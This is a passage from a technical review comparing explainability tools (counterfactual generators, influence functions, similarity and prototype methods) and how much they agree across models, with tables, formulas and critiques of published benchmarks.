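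### Can a valid counterfactual be wrong?

Brughmans and colleagues stress that counterfactuals can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each one changes the model's prediction by definition. They take strong disagreement as a sign that a single explanation can't capture the whole decision.

This is correct if any change of prediction will do, but most of these tools are also designed to keep the change to the input small, and a valid counterfactual can fail at that. DiCE's counterfactual for the widow is valid, but it gave her a larger capital gain than NICE(spars) did and also made her 24 years older. NICE(spars)'s counterfactual is therefore closer under any distance that adds up the changes in each feature, whatever the weights. CFproto is harder to compare with NICE(spars) because it is also designed to produce plausible counterfactuals, and may move further from the original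 input to do so.

A valid counterfactual can also mislead. A person who sees only the capital gain may assume that sex and race played no part in the prediction, but the counterfactual shows only that changing the capital gain is enough to change the prediction. SEDC's counterfactual, which describes a never-married man as a "wife", is valid but would be useless as advice.

### Native and generated counterfactuals

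The NICE paper shows that native counterfactuals trade closeness for realism. It ranks ten tools on each query, and WIT and NICE(none) had the best average ranks for plausibility with the neural network, at about 3.1. For sparsity, they averaged about 5.3, compared with 1.4 for NICE(spars). These results come from the designers of NICE, and a tool is ranked last whenever it fails, which favours tools that always return a counterfactual.

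An independent benchmark supports the same trade-off, though its case-based tool adapts past cases and isn't strictly native. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 tools on 18 datasets, using the same data splits, preprocessing and models for every tool. No tool was best at everything. SACE, the case-based tool, fitted the data best but returned instances much further from the query than the others did. CADEX, which adapts adversarial attacks, returned the closest counterfactuals, but they could lie in regions with little data.

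SACE and CBR come from the same 2020 paper by Mark Keane and Barry Smyth, yet CBR had the worst plausibility rank of all ten tools in the NICE paper. The two benchmarks measure plausibility differently, and CBR's many failures lowered its rank, so the results may not contradict each other. But they show that a tool's reputation can depend as much on the benchmark as on its algorithm. Furman and colleagues also score each tool separately, so their results can't show how often two tools return similar instances.

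Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues directly compare native and generated counterfactuals in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). They tested four tools on the Adult and German Credit datasets, using XGBoost, a popular way of training many decision trees, and set each tool to return five counterfactuals per query. The native tool, DiCE-KDTree, returns only real training instances, while the other three generate counterfactuals through random sampling, a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning. They conclude that generated counterfactuals are better, partly because the native tool performed poorly on several measures.

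One of those measures, the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest training instance, seems to be faulty. It should be zero for a native counterfactual, but the published averages for DiCE-KDTree are exactly 8 and 13. These are the numbers of categorical features in the two datasets, as if every categorical value had failed to match. The same problem may have inflated the reported number of changed features, which is almost 11 out of 12 for Adult.

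The individual counterfactuals printed are more informative, though they cover only a few queries. The native tool changed three to five of the 12 features for an unusual person in Adult, and seven to 11 of 20 for an unusual applicant in German Credit. Random sampling changed one or two in each case. When race, sex, marital status and native country had to stay fixed, the native tool found no suitable training instance for a typical person in Adult, whereas the other tools all returned counterfactuals.

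Yuan and colleagues also prefer generated counterfactuals for privacy, since a native one reveals a real person's record. However, a tool that generates its counterfactuals can still return a real person's record. For the unusual person in Adult, one of the genetic algorithm's counterfactuals is identical to one from the native tool: a 26-year-old with a bachelor's degree who works 45 hours a week.

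## Measured agreement among influence, similarity and prototype tools

Influence and nearest-neighbour tools score every training instance, so researchers can compare two tools' full rankings as well as their top-ranked instances. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) made both comparisons for BERT, a language model that people fine-tune for tasks such as classifying text. They wanted to know whether a fast similarity search could replace influence functions. An influence function over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per query, while a similarity search took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

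### Similarity and gradient tools on BERT

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two tasks, labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST dataset) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). Three of their tools compared the model's final-layer features for the query and a training instance, using Euclidean distance, cosine or the dot product. Five tools used gradients: influence functions, a normalised version called relative influence, the dot product of the two instances' loss gradients, their cosine, and representer points, which multiply the feature dot product by a weight that depends on the training instance's loss.

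For 100 queries and 500 training instances, they measured agreement with Spearman's $\rho$, the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of instance $i$ and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Influence functions ranked the instances much as the gradient dot product did, and relative influence ranked them much as the gradient cosine did. The similarity tools correlated only modestly with the gradient tools.

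The first of these results seems to conflict with the FashionMNIST experiment by Li and colleagues, where adding the inverse Hessian changed the ranking almost completely. The way Pezeshkpour and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian may partly explain the difference. They used LiSSA with a large scaling factor to help it converge, but with a large factor and few iterations, LiSSA returns something close to the original gradient. Their influence functions may therefore have made little use of the Hessian.

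The modest correlation between the two groups is easier to explain, at least for gradients taken from the last linear layer, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues used in most of their tests. Let $\phi$ be an instance's features and $e$ its error vector, meaning the predicted class probabilities minus the correct ones. With the usual cross-entropy loss and no bias term, the gradient is the outer product of $e$ and $\phi$, so the dot product of two gradients is

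$$\langle g_q,g_i\rangle=(e_q^\top e_i)\,(\phi_q^\top\phi_i)$$

The first factor contains the two parts that Li and colleagues added to feature similarity when they searched for wrong answers. The second factor is the similarity tool's score.

With two classes, the cosine of the error vectors is +1 if the two instances have the same label and −1 otherwise. The gradient cosine therefore ranks same-label instances in the same order as feature cosine does. If all feature cosines are positive, it ranks the other instances below them, in the reverse of their feature-cosine order. When half the training instances share the query's label, $\rho$ between the two tools is about 0 if labels are unrelated to similarity. If every same-label instance is closer to the query than every other instance, $\rho$ is 0.75, and the top halves of the two lists are identical. So $\rho$ can be modest even when the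 tools agree completely on the instances a user would see.

### Vector length can matter more than the type of tool

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used each training instance as a query and checked whether the tool ranked that instance first. In another test, they took queries that the MNLI model had wrongly labelled as entailment because the two sentences shared many words, then measured the word overlap in the top training instance. Finally, they removed each query's top 500 training instances, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the original prediction.

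| Tool | Can long vectors dominate? | Finds the query itself, SST | Word overlap of top instance | Change after removing 500, SST | Change after removing 500, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | No | 100% | 0.56 | −0.540 | −0.266 |
| Feature cosine | No | 100% | 0.56 | −0.430 | −0.306 |
| Feature dot product | Yes | 0.73% | 0.44 | −0.513 | −0.273 |
| Gradient cosine | No | 95.9% | 0.55 | −0.528 | −0.279 |
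| Relative influence | No | 95.8% | 0.55 | −0.537 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | Yes | 0.01% | 0.43 | −0.516 | −0.446 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.01% | 0.43 | −0.526 | −0.407 |
| Representer points | Yes | 0.01% | 0.43 | −0.490 | −0.230 |
| Random selection | | | 0.40 | −0.021 | −0.029 |

In the first two tests, the tools group by whether they normalise their vectors, rather than into similarity and gradient tools. Feature cosine behaves like gradient cosine, and the feature dot product behaves like the gradient dot product. Without normalisation, a few training instances with very long vectors rank first for almost any query, so the dot-product tools can't find the query even when it is in the training set. In the six-point example, the inner product ranked F above much closer points for the same reason.

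*RelatIF* (2020), which introduced relative influence, gives an example from a network that classifies surnames by language of origin. For one Russian name, the ordinary influence function returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese. Relative influence returned names ending in "kov", like the query. *AIDE* instead adds closeness to the query as a separate criterion, because normalising can hide outliers that would be useful when the query is also an outlier.

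The tools get nearly the same scores on the removal test on SST, although they rank training instances differently. Removing 500 instances takes away 7% of the SST training set, and many different sets of that size could weaken a prediction by about the same amount. Two tools can therefore score equally well on a removal test while returning different instances.

### Twelve tools on seven language models

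Schoenegger and Roth made a much broader comparison of 12 tools in four groups. Four use loss gradients, which are left raw, scaled to unit length, adjusted as in the Adam optimiser, or multiplied by an approximate inverse Hessian. Three use the model's internal states, two use separate embedding models, and three measure word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the tools on 1,000 random documents.

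They measured agreement between rankings in three ways. The first two were Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$, which count disagreement anywhere in the list. The third, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to the top:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of instances that appear in both top-$d$ lists, and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight falls with depth. The measures can give opposite results. Suppose $p=0.5$, one tool ranks ten documents from 1 to 10, and two other tools rank them as follows.

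| Second ranking | Shared in top three | $\rho$ | $\tau$ | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first three, other seven reversed | 3 of 3 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| First three swapped with next three | 0 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

The first match is better for showing users three documents, and the second is better for discarding the worst half of a dataset.

Schoenegger and Roth also measured representational alignment, which doesn't involve a query at all. Each tool turns every document into a vector $r$, and the question is whether two tools consider the same pairs of documents similar. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which for centred vectors is

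$$\mathrm{CKA}(r_i,r_j)=\frac{\lVert r_i^\top r_j\rVert_F^2}{\lVert r_i^\top r_i\rVert_F\,\lVert r_j^\top r_j\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of similarities match up to scale.

Schoenegger and Roth found strong representational alignment within the gradient group and within the embedding group, but generally weak alignment across groups. Rank agreement was much lower. Only the two embedding tools also clearly agreed on rankings, so the paper's abstract overstates agreement among the gradient tools when it describes moderate rank agreement within groups. Rank correlation between gradient and embedding tools was negligible. Correlations were considerably lower overall than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found for BERT, but in both studies gradient and Hessian tools were closer to each other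 than to tools from other groups.

Representational alignment between two tools does not guarantee that they rank documents similarly. BM25, a standard search-engine formula for matching words, had relatively high alignment with the tool that summarises the model's attention patterns, but the two ranked documents differently for a given query.

### Predicting which of two documents ranks higher

Schoenegger and Roth's last measure is how accurately one tool's scores predict which of two documents another tool ranks higher. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents. They used 80% of the pairs to fit a logistic regression whose only input was the difference between the first tool's scores for the two documents, then tested it on the rest, where guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

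Only pairs of tools from the same group consistently scored above 0.75. Among pairs from different groups, only those combining a word-overlap tool with an embedding tool exceeded 0.65. Even within a group, the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradient tools reached just 0.56 on the general instructions, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets.

Frequent agreement on pairs is compatible with a weak correlation, because the two use different scales. Without ties, if two tools put a share $s$ of all pairs in the same order, then

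$$\tau=2s-1$$

so agreeing on 60% of pairs gives a $\tau$ of only 0.2, and agreeing on 65% gives 0.3.

This doesn't explain why raw-gradient tools and the Hessian-adjusted tool had negligible rank correlation but high accuracy on pairs, the result that Schoenegger and Roth stress most. An accuracy of 0.75 should correspond to a $\tau$ of about 0.5. They interpret the gap as agreement on local comparisons without agreement on the whole ranking, but the pairs are a random draw from the whole sample, so the pair test is no more local than $\tau$.

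A more likely explanation is that the regression can learn a negative weight. With a single input and no intercept, it can essentially only keep or reverse the first tool's order, separately for each query. If two tools agree on 80% of pairs for one query and 20% for another, their $\tau$ values are 0.6 and −0.6, which average to 0. The regression is still right about 80% of the time on both queries, by reversing the order for the second. A difference in sign convention wouldn't have this effect, because it would reverse the order for every query and make the average strongly negative.

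This limits the test as evidence that a tool needing little compute can replace one needing a lot. If the direction of the relationship changes between queries, the user has to know the direction for each new query, and the regression learned it from 1,600 comparisons made by the compute-heavy tool. Schoenegger and Roth could check whether the direction changes by reporting how often the fitted weight is negative.

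For four tools and the Olmo 3 model, they also searched each dataset for the query on which two tools' top-five document lists overlapped most. The table gives the number of shared documents for that query.

| Pair of tools | Fact tracing | Maths | Code | Reading | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients and BM25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw gradients and embedding model | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
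| Raw gradients and last hidden state | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| BM25 and embedding model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BM25 and last hidden state | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Embedding model and last hidden state | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Even in these best cases, raw gradients and BM25 never shared more than two of their top five documents (first row). BM25 often matched the repeated wording of prompt templates, while gradients tended to group documents by the behaviour they teach. For some queries, gradients put safety refusals next to questions about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the two have little vocabulary in common.

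### Lists that look alike

Even when two tools return similar-looking instances, they may not have found what caused the output. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that trace a diffusion model's images to its training data. Two of the tools, CLIP and DINO, are separately trained image encoders that rank training images by visual similarity without using the diffusion model. Others, including D-TRAK, DAS and the paper's own TID, use the diffusion model's gradients.

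For a generated picture of skateboarding, the top eight images from every tool showed skateboarding. For a generated picture of a car, every tool except D-TRAK mainly returned cars. These lists would give a user little reason to prefer the gradient tools to plain visual similarity.

Liu and colleagues then tested the tools by retraining. They generated 20 images, removed the top 2% of training images for each, retrained the model, and regenerated the 20 images from the same random noise. If the removed images had mattered, the regenerated ones should look different. The scores below measure how well these changes can be distinguished from the changes after random removal, where 0.5 means no better than random and 1 means perfectly distinguishable.

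| Tool | Uses the diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO | No | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | Yes | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| TID | Yes | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

D-TRAK's list for the car was the least convincing, with boats, aircraft and a dog, but D-TRAK did slightly better than both image encoders on CIFAR-10. TID did far better than either encoder. On MS-COCO, the dataset with the skateboarding picture, the gap was smaller, and DAS was no better than DINO.

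The lists and the scores cover different parts of the ranking. Liu and colleagues printed eight images for one query per dataset and did not measure how many images the tools had in common. The retraining test on CIFAR-10 removed 1,000 images per query. Part of the gap may also come from the number of images removed, because CLIP's lists for different queries overlapped more. Its CIFAR-10 model was retrained without 13,025 images, compared with 15,419 for TID.

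The lowest-ranked images differed more visibly. CLIP put posters full of text last, while TID put objects on plain white backgrounds last. This is partly because TID squares its score, so its lowest-ranked images are those with almost no effect in either direction, whereas CLIP's are those least similar to the query. A correlation over the full ranking would count this difference as disagreement, even though few users would care about it.

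### Nearest neighbours and the choice of feature space

The examples a nearest-neighbour tool returns depend on the space in which it measures distance. The options Poché and colleagues list include raw inputs, weighted inputs, hidden-layer features and saliency maps, which show how much each input feature contributed to the prediction.

Yadav and Chaudhuri used 1,000 queries to test how the choice of layer affects how often the nearest neighbour's label matches the network's prediction. The match rate rose from 96.2% in the first layer to 99.8% in the last on MNIST, and from 32.8% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10. For most CIFAR-10 queries, a tool that searched the first layer would therefore return a neighbour from a class the network didn't predict.

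They then compared neighbours in the last layer with influence functions. They removed the top 1 to 20 instances for each query, retrained the network, and counted how often the predicted class changed.

| Dataset and tool | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neighbours | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, influence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, neighbours | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 19.5% |
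| CIFAR-10, influence | 23% | 19% | 22% | 21% |

Yadav and Chaudhuri conclude that the two tools behave similarly, and suggest this may be because they searched for influential instances in a sample of only 1,000. But the CIFAR-10 figures are probably weak evidence about either tool. Removing one image from a large training set is unlikely to change a fifth of predictions, and removing 20 had no greater effect than removing one. Most of the changes may come from retraining, and removing random images would have shown whether they do. The experiment also doesn't measure how many instances the two tools share, only the effects of removing them.

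Influence and similarity tools can be expected to select different instances. Koh and Liang identify two things that influence takes into account in logistic regression and Euclidean distance ignores. Training instances have more influence if their loss is high, or if their gradients point in directions where the rest of the data vary little, because the other instances then do little to counteract a change. *RelatIF* also found clear differences between its results and nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, although its results were closer to the query than those of ordinary influence functions.

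But how well similarity tools agree with gradient tools depends on the feature space, and better features can greatly strengthen a weak correlation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that similarity in Sentence-BERT, a separate encoder they had not fine-tuned on the task, had very little correlation with any other tool. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network, TIDE, to turn the diffusion model's internal activations into embeddings whose cosine similarities reproduce TID's ranking. On newly generated images, $\rho$ between TIDE and TID was 0.87, 0.89 and 0.86 on the three datasets. Sun et al. (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, also trained a text encoder for attribution and matched the performance of leading gradient tools.

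### How prototype tools choose

Prototype tools return a set that stays the same for every query, so rank correlation doesn't apply to them, and the natural measure is how many instances two sets share. Two well-known tools, MMD-critic and ProtoDash, both try to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how badly a set of prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_m$ matches a dataset $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

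$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,p_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(p_i,p_j)$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two points are. It is commonly $e^{-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$, where the width $\sigma$ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. The second term rewards prototypes that are close to many data points, and the third penalises prototypes that are close to each other.

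MMD-critic adds one prototype at a time, always the one that reduces the discrepancy most. ProtoDash also adds prototypes one at a time, but it gives each a non-negative weight instead of the equal weight $1/m$. At each step, it adds the point whose weight would reduce the discrepancy fastest if raised from zero, then recalculates all the weights.

The two rules can be compared directly. Let $\mu_j$ be the average similarity of point $j$ to the whole dataset. With the kernel above, both tools start with the point $a$ that has the highest $\mu$. For the second prototype, they pick the point with the highest value of

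$$\text{MMD-critic: }\ \mu_j-\tfrac12\,k(a,j)\qquad\qquad\text{ProtoDash: }\ \mu_j-\mu_a\,k(a,j)$$

When $\mu_a$ is above one half, ProtoDash penalises closeness to the first prototype more heavily, and so tends to look further away. Applying both rules to the six points, without separating the classes, gives these pairs:

| Space and kernel width | MMD-critic | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|
| Position $x$, width 1 | B, D | B, D |
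| Position $x$, width 3 | C, E | C, F |
| Model output $0.273x$, width 1 | C, E | C, F |

With a kernel width of 1, the tools agree. With a width of 3, both switch to a different first prototype, and they no longer agree on the second. ProtoDash picks the outlier F but gives it only about a third as much weight as C, whereas MMD-critic can't give prototypes different weights. The last row keeps the width at 1 but measures similarity between the model's outputs. This shrinks every distance, so it has the same effect as a wider kernel on the original positions.

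The number of prototypes also affects agreement. If each tool adds a third prototype at width 1, both choose F and still agree completely. At width 3, MMD-critic adds A and ProtoDash adds E, so they share two of three prototypes, up from one of two. Both tools keep their earlier choices as the set grows, but other prototype tools may not. For example, k-medoids, which minimises the total distance from each point to its nearest prototype, returns C or D when selecting one prototype, but B and E when selecting two.

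Real datasets may show more or less overlap than six points on a line. Neither Pezeshkpour and colleagues nor Schoenegger and Roth included a prototype, counterfactual or adversarial tool, and Pawelczyk and colleagues compared only counterfactual and adversarial tools. These studies used different models, datasets and measures, so their results can't be combined into an agreement rate for all four families.

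## How the learning algorithm and model complexity affect disagreement

Explanation tools might disagree more about a deep neural network than about a small decision tree. Testing this means keeping the tools fixed and changing the model, either by switching the learning algorithm or by making the model more complex, such as by adding layers or parameters. The closest studies of influence tools checked how well a single tool predicts the results of retraining, and those of counterfactual tools compared average scores such as distance, so most of this work did not measure disagreement.

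### Influence functions on larger networks

Basu and colleagues produced the best-known early evidence that influence functions get worse as networks grow. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because it needs only a small network, for which they could compute the Hessian exactly. They took the test flower with the highest loss and removed training flowers from the top sixth, one at a time. After each removal, they continued training the finished network and compared the change in loss with the influence estimate.

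For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the drop was considerable by a depth of eight.

They then tested image classifiers, listed here roughly from smallest to largest. The figures are rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

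| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The correlation never rises from one row to the next with weight decay, but follows no clear order without it. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had a higher correlation without weight decay than with it. Basu and colleagues suggest that each architecture may need its own weight decay setting.

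Each correlation also comes from one test image and 40 training images. A correlation of 0.44 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.66 from sampling error alone, so the table can't show whether VGG13 and ResNet50 differ on MNIST. The results also depend on the test image chosen. LeNet's correlation on MNIST was 0.29 instead of 0.51 for an image with median loss.

### The role of curvature

Basu and colleagues partly blame curvature, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This eigenvalue is how sharply the loss bends in the direction where it bends most. On the Iris dataset, curvature rose with network depth. Raising the weight decay of a deep network from 0.03 to 0.075 reduced the curvature substantially and improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

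High curvature can't cause the error by itself, though. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 makes the curvature 100 times larger, but retraining still gives the same parameters and the influence function still gives the same estimate of how they change. The derivation for the six-point example shows what does matter, if we keep one more term:

$$\epsilon\,\ell_z'(\hat w)+R''(\hat w)\,\Delta+\epsilon\,\ell_z''(\hat w)\,\Delta+\tfrac12R'''(\hat w)\,\Delta^2\approx0$$

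The influence function drops the last two terms. The $R'''$ term is large when the curvature changes as the parameters move. It is zero for a linear model with squared loss, but generally not for a neural network. The $\ell_z''$ term is large when the removed instance contributes much of the curvature, which leverage measures. Average leverage rises with the number of parameters, so adding parameters makes influence functions less accurate even when the loss is quadratic.

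Weight decay reduces leverage because it adds curvature to the loss that does not come from any instance. In the six-point example, adding a penalty of $55w^2$ to the total loss doubles the curvature and halves every point's leverage. F's leverage falls from 0.655 to 0.327, so the influence function captures 67% of F's effect on the slope instead of 35%.

But the penalty also changes the correct answer. It lowers the slope from 0.273 to 0.136. The output at F is then below F's label, so F pulls the slope up instead of down. The point whose removal changes the slope most is now A instead of F.

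| Point removed | Estimated change in $w$ with the penalty | Exact change in $w$ with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.0161 | −0.0176 |
| B or E | −0.0132 | −0.0137 |
| C or D | −0.0079 | −0.0079 |
| F | −0.0099 | −0.0147 |

Each estimate's relative error is half what it was, but the rank correlation with retraining falls from 1 to 0.82 because the estimates now rank B and E above F. Researchers who looked only at rank correlations would conclude that weight decay had made the influence function worse.

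### Is the validation procedure at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. Weight decay still helped. They attribute the difference from the original study to its lack of repetition and statistical testing.

Another difference between the two experiments, which may matter more, is that Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. In their depth experiment, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer stayed the same size however deep the network was. Once the earlier layers are frozen, fitting the last one with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, the kind on which influence functions work best. This experiment was therefore unlikely to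 show much effect of depth.

Like the earlier studies, Epifano and colleagues found that the correlation declines in larger models. On MNIST, it was much lower for LeNet and VGG13 than for a small fully connected network, even with weight decay. They agree that the decline occurs but dispute its cause, which they suspect is the way researchers check the estimates.

Their stronger objection is to retraining from the finished model. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the network left its minimum. Basu and colleagues had seen a similar problem with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Two extra epochs of training on all 1.2 million images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on another by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single image, so the correlations below 0.15 that they found on ImageNet are weak evidence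 against influence functions.

Larger datasets add to the problem. Removing one instance changes its weight by $1/n$, which Epifano and colleagues put at about 0.0066 for Iris and 0.000016 for MNIST. Larger models are usually trained on larger datasets, so as models grow, the effect researchers try to measure shrinks and the noise increases.

The other objection is that rank correlation can miss large errors. Epifano and colleagues show two networks with correlations of about 0.85, although the estimates match the retraining results in one and differ greatly in the other. This weakness makes rank correlation too lenient, so it can't explain why correlations for large networks are low.

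### What later work changed

Later research mostly supports the objection to retraining. Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to differences between what influence functions measure and what retraining measures. MAGIC later predicted retraining results closely for a language model far larger than a ResNet-50 when the randomness of training was fixed, so size alone doesn't make the effects of training data unpredictable.

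MAGIC's test also removed 1% of the data at a time, which gives a stronger signal than removing one instance. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) made an even larger change by training models on 100 random halves of each dataset. They added up the influence scores of the instances in each half, then computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between these totals and the models' actual outputs.

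| Model | Dataset | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | MNIST | 0.50 |
| Simple convolutional network | FashionMNIST | 0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | Flowers102 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Food101 | 0.43 |

The scores fall much less than those of Basu and colleagues, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. The dataset also changes with the model. The simple network's score fell by 0.03 when only the dataset changed, and the whole drop from the simplest setting to the most complex is only 0.07.

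Estimators have also improved. EK-FAC, a newer approximation than LiSSA, uses K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one again. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that its error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. However, their proof assumes that EK-FAC is wrong only about the amounts of curvature, so it leaves out any error in the directions.

### Accuracy is not agreement

All of these results compare one tool with retraining, so they don't show directly how often two tools disagree. The two measurements are related, however. If two tools each have a positive rank correlation of $r$ with the same retraining results, their correlation with each other is at least

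$$2r^2-1$$

If two tools both have $r=0.97$, the figure for the small Iris network with weight decay, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.88. If both have $r=0.508$, the figure without weight decay, that correlation could be anywhere from −0.48 to 1. Two highly accurate tools must therefore agree, but two less accurate tools may agree or disagree.

In the six-point example with the penalty, gradient similarity and the influence function give the same ranking, apart from sign convention, although both are inaccurate and correlate with retraining at only 0.82. Gradient similarity multiplies the slope of the loss at a training point by the slope at the query, and the influence function divides that product by the curvature. Because the model has only one parameter, the curvature is the same number for every training point, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking.

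More parameters allow the tools to disagree more, because the inverse Hessian then weights some directions more than others. The disagreement depends on how unequal the curvature is across directions, not on how high it is in the steepest one. It can be large even without a deep network. In Li and colleagues' experiment on FashionMNIST, rankings with and without the inverse Hessian were almost unrelated for a logistic regression.

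### Tools built for tree models

Changing the learning algorithm can also change which tools are available. Influence functions and TracIn need gradients with respect to continuous parameters, but a decision tree also contains splits, which don't change smoothly. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) adapts TracIn and representer points to models that add up many small trees, and compares the adapted tools with existing ones on 22 datasets. BoostIn, the adapted version of TracIn, did at least as well as earlier tools and ran about 10,000 times faster. Leave-one-out retraining consistently found the single most influential instance but was poor at finding the most influential set.

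An adapted tool may also measure something different from the original tool. A common shortcut keeps a tree's splits fixed and lets only the values in its leaves change. The threshold model in the six-point example is effectively a tree with one split. Removing D moves that split from 0 to 0.5 and reverses the prediction for a query at 0.3. With the split fixed, each leaf still contains only one label after D is removed, so D would get an influence of zero.

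Some counterfactual tools are just as specialised. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) compares several that work only on tree ensembles such as random forests. OCEAN finds the best possible counterfactual by solving an integer program, while Feature Tweaking changes the query along the trees' decision paths until the prediction flips. If a researcher uses OCEAN on a forest and a gradient search on a neural network, they can't tell whether the tool or the model caused a difference in the results.

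### Counterfactual tools on three kinds of model

Moreira and colleagues ran the same tools on a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network for each of five datasets. They drew 20 test instances per dataset and ran each tool five times on every instance. All four tools ran on the two datasets with only numerical features, but only DiCE and CFproto ran on the other three. They conclude that the type of model has no significant impact on counterfactuals.

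The table gives their averages for the two numerical datasets. "Wachter" is the search method of Wachter and colleagues. Growing Spheres looks for the nearest instance in the other class, with a penalty on the number of features changed.

| Dataset and tool | Features changed: tree | Forest | Network | Manhattan distance: tree | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (30 features), Growing Spheres | 1.73 | 7.36 | 12.06 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
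| Breast Cancer, DiCE | 2.43 | 7.40 | 2.46 | 0.94 | 3.13 | 1.35 |
| Breast Cancer, CFproto | 29.60 | 29.60 | 29.60 | 9.83 | 9.83 | 9.83 |
| Breast Cancer, Wachter | 30.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 24.84 | 24.84 | 24.84 |
| Diabetes (8 features), Growing Spheres | 1.25 | 3.56 | 5.17 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Diabetes, DiCE | 1.53 | 1.86 | 1.66 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Diabetes, CFproto | 6.58 | 6.33 | 6.78 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 2.60 |
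| Diabetes, Wachter | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

The model clearly affects the counterfactuals that Growing Spheres produces. On both datasets, they are about eight times further from the query for the neural network than for the decision tree, and they change four to seven times as many features. DiCE's counterfactuals vary much less across models, except for the forest on Breast Cancer. On the three mixed datasets, DiCE changes 1.4 to 2.4 features on average, whatever the model.

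The case for no effect therefore depends heavily on CFproto and Wachter, whose results on Breast Cancer look wrong. Three different models give identical averages to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the search was responding to the models. Both tools follow gradients, and a tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so they have no gradient to follow. Flat output can't explain the neural network's results, which suggest a failed search or an error in the data.

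One printed example suggests that Wachter's search failed. For a 34-year-old patient in the Diabetes dataset, it raised age to 81, body mass index to 67 and the number of pregnancies from 7 to 17. These are about the highest values in the dataset, so the search apparently went to the limit of the permitted range. A search that always ends there would return nearly the same instance for any model.

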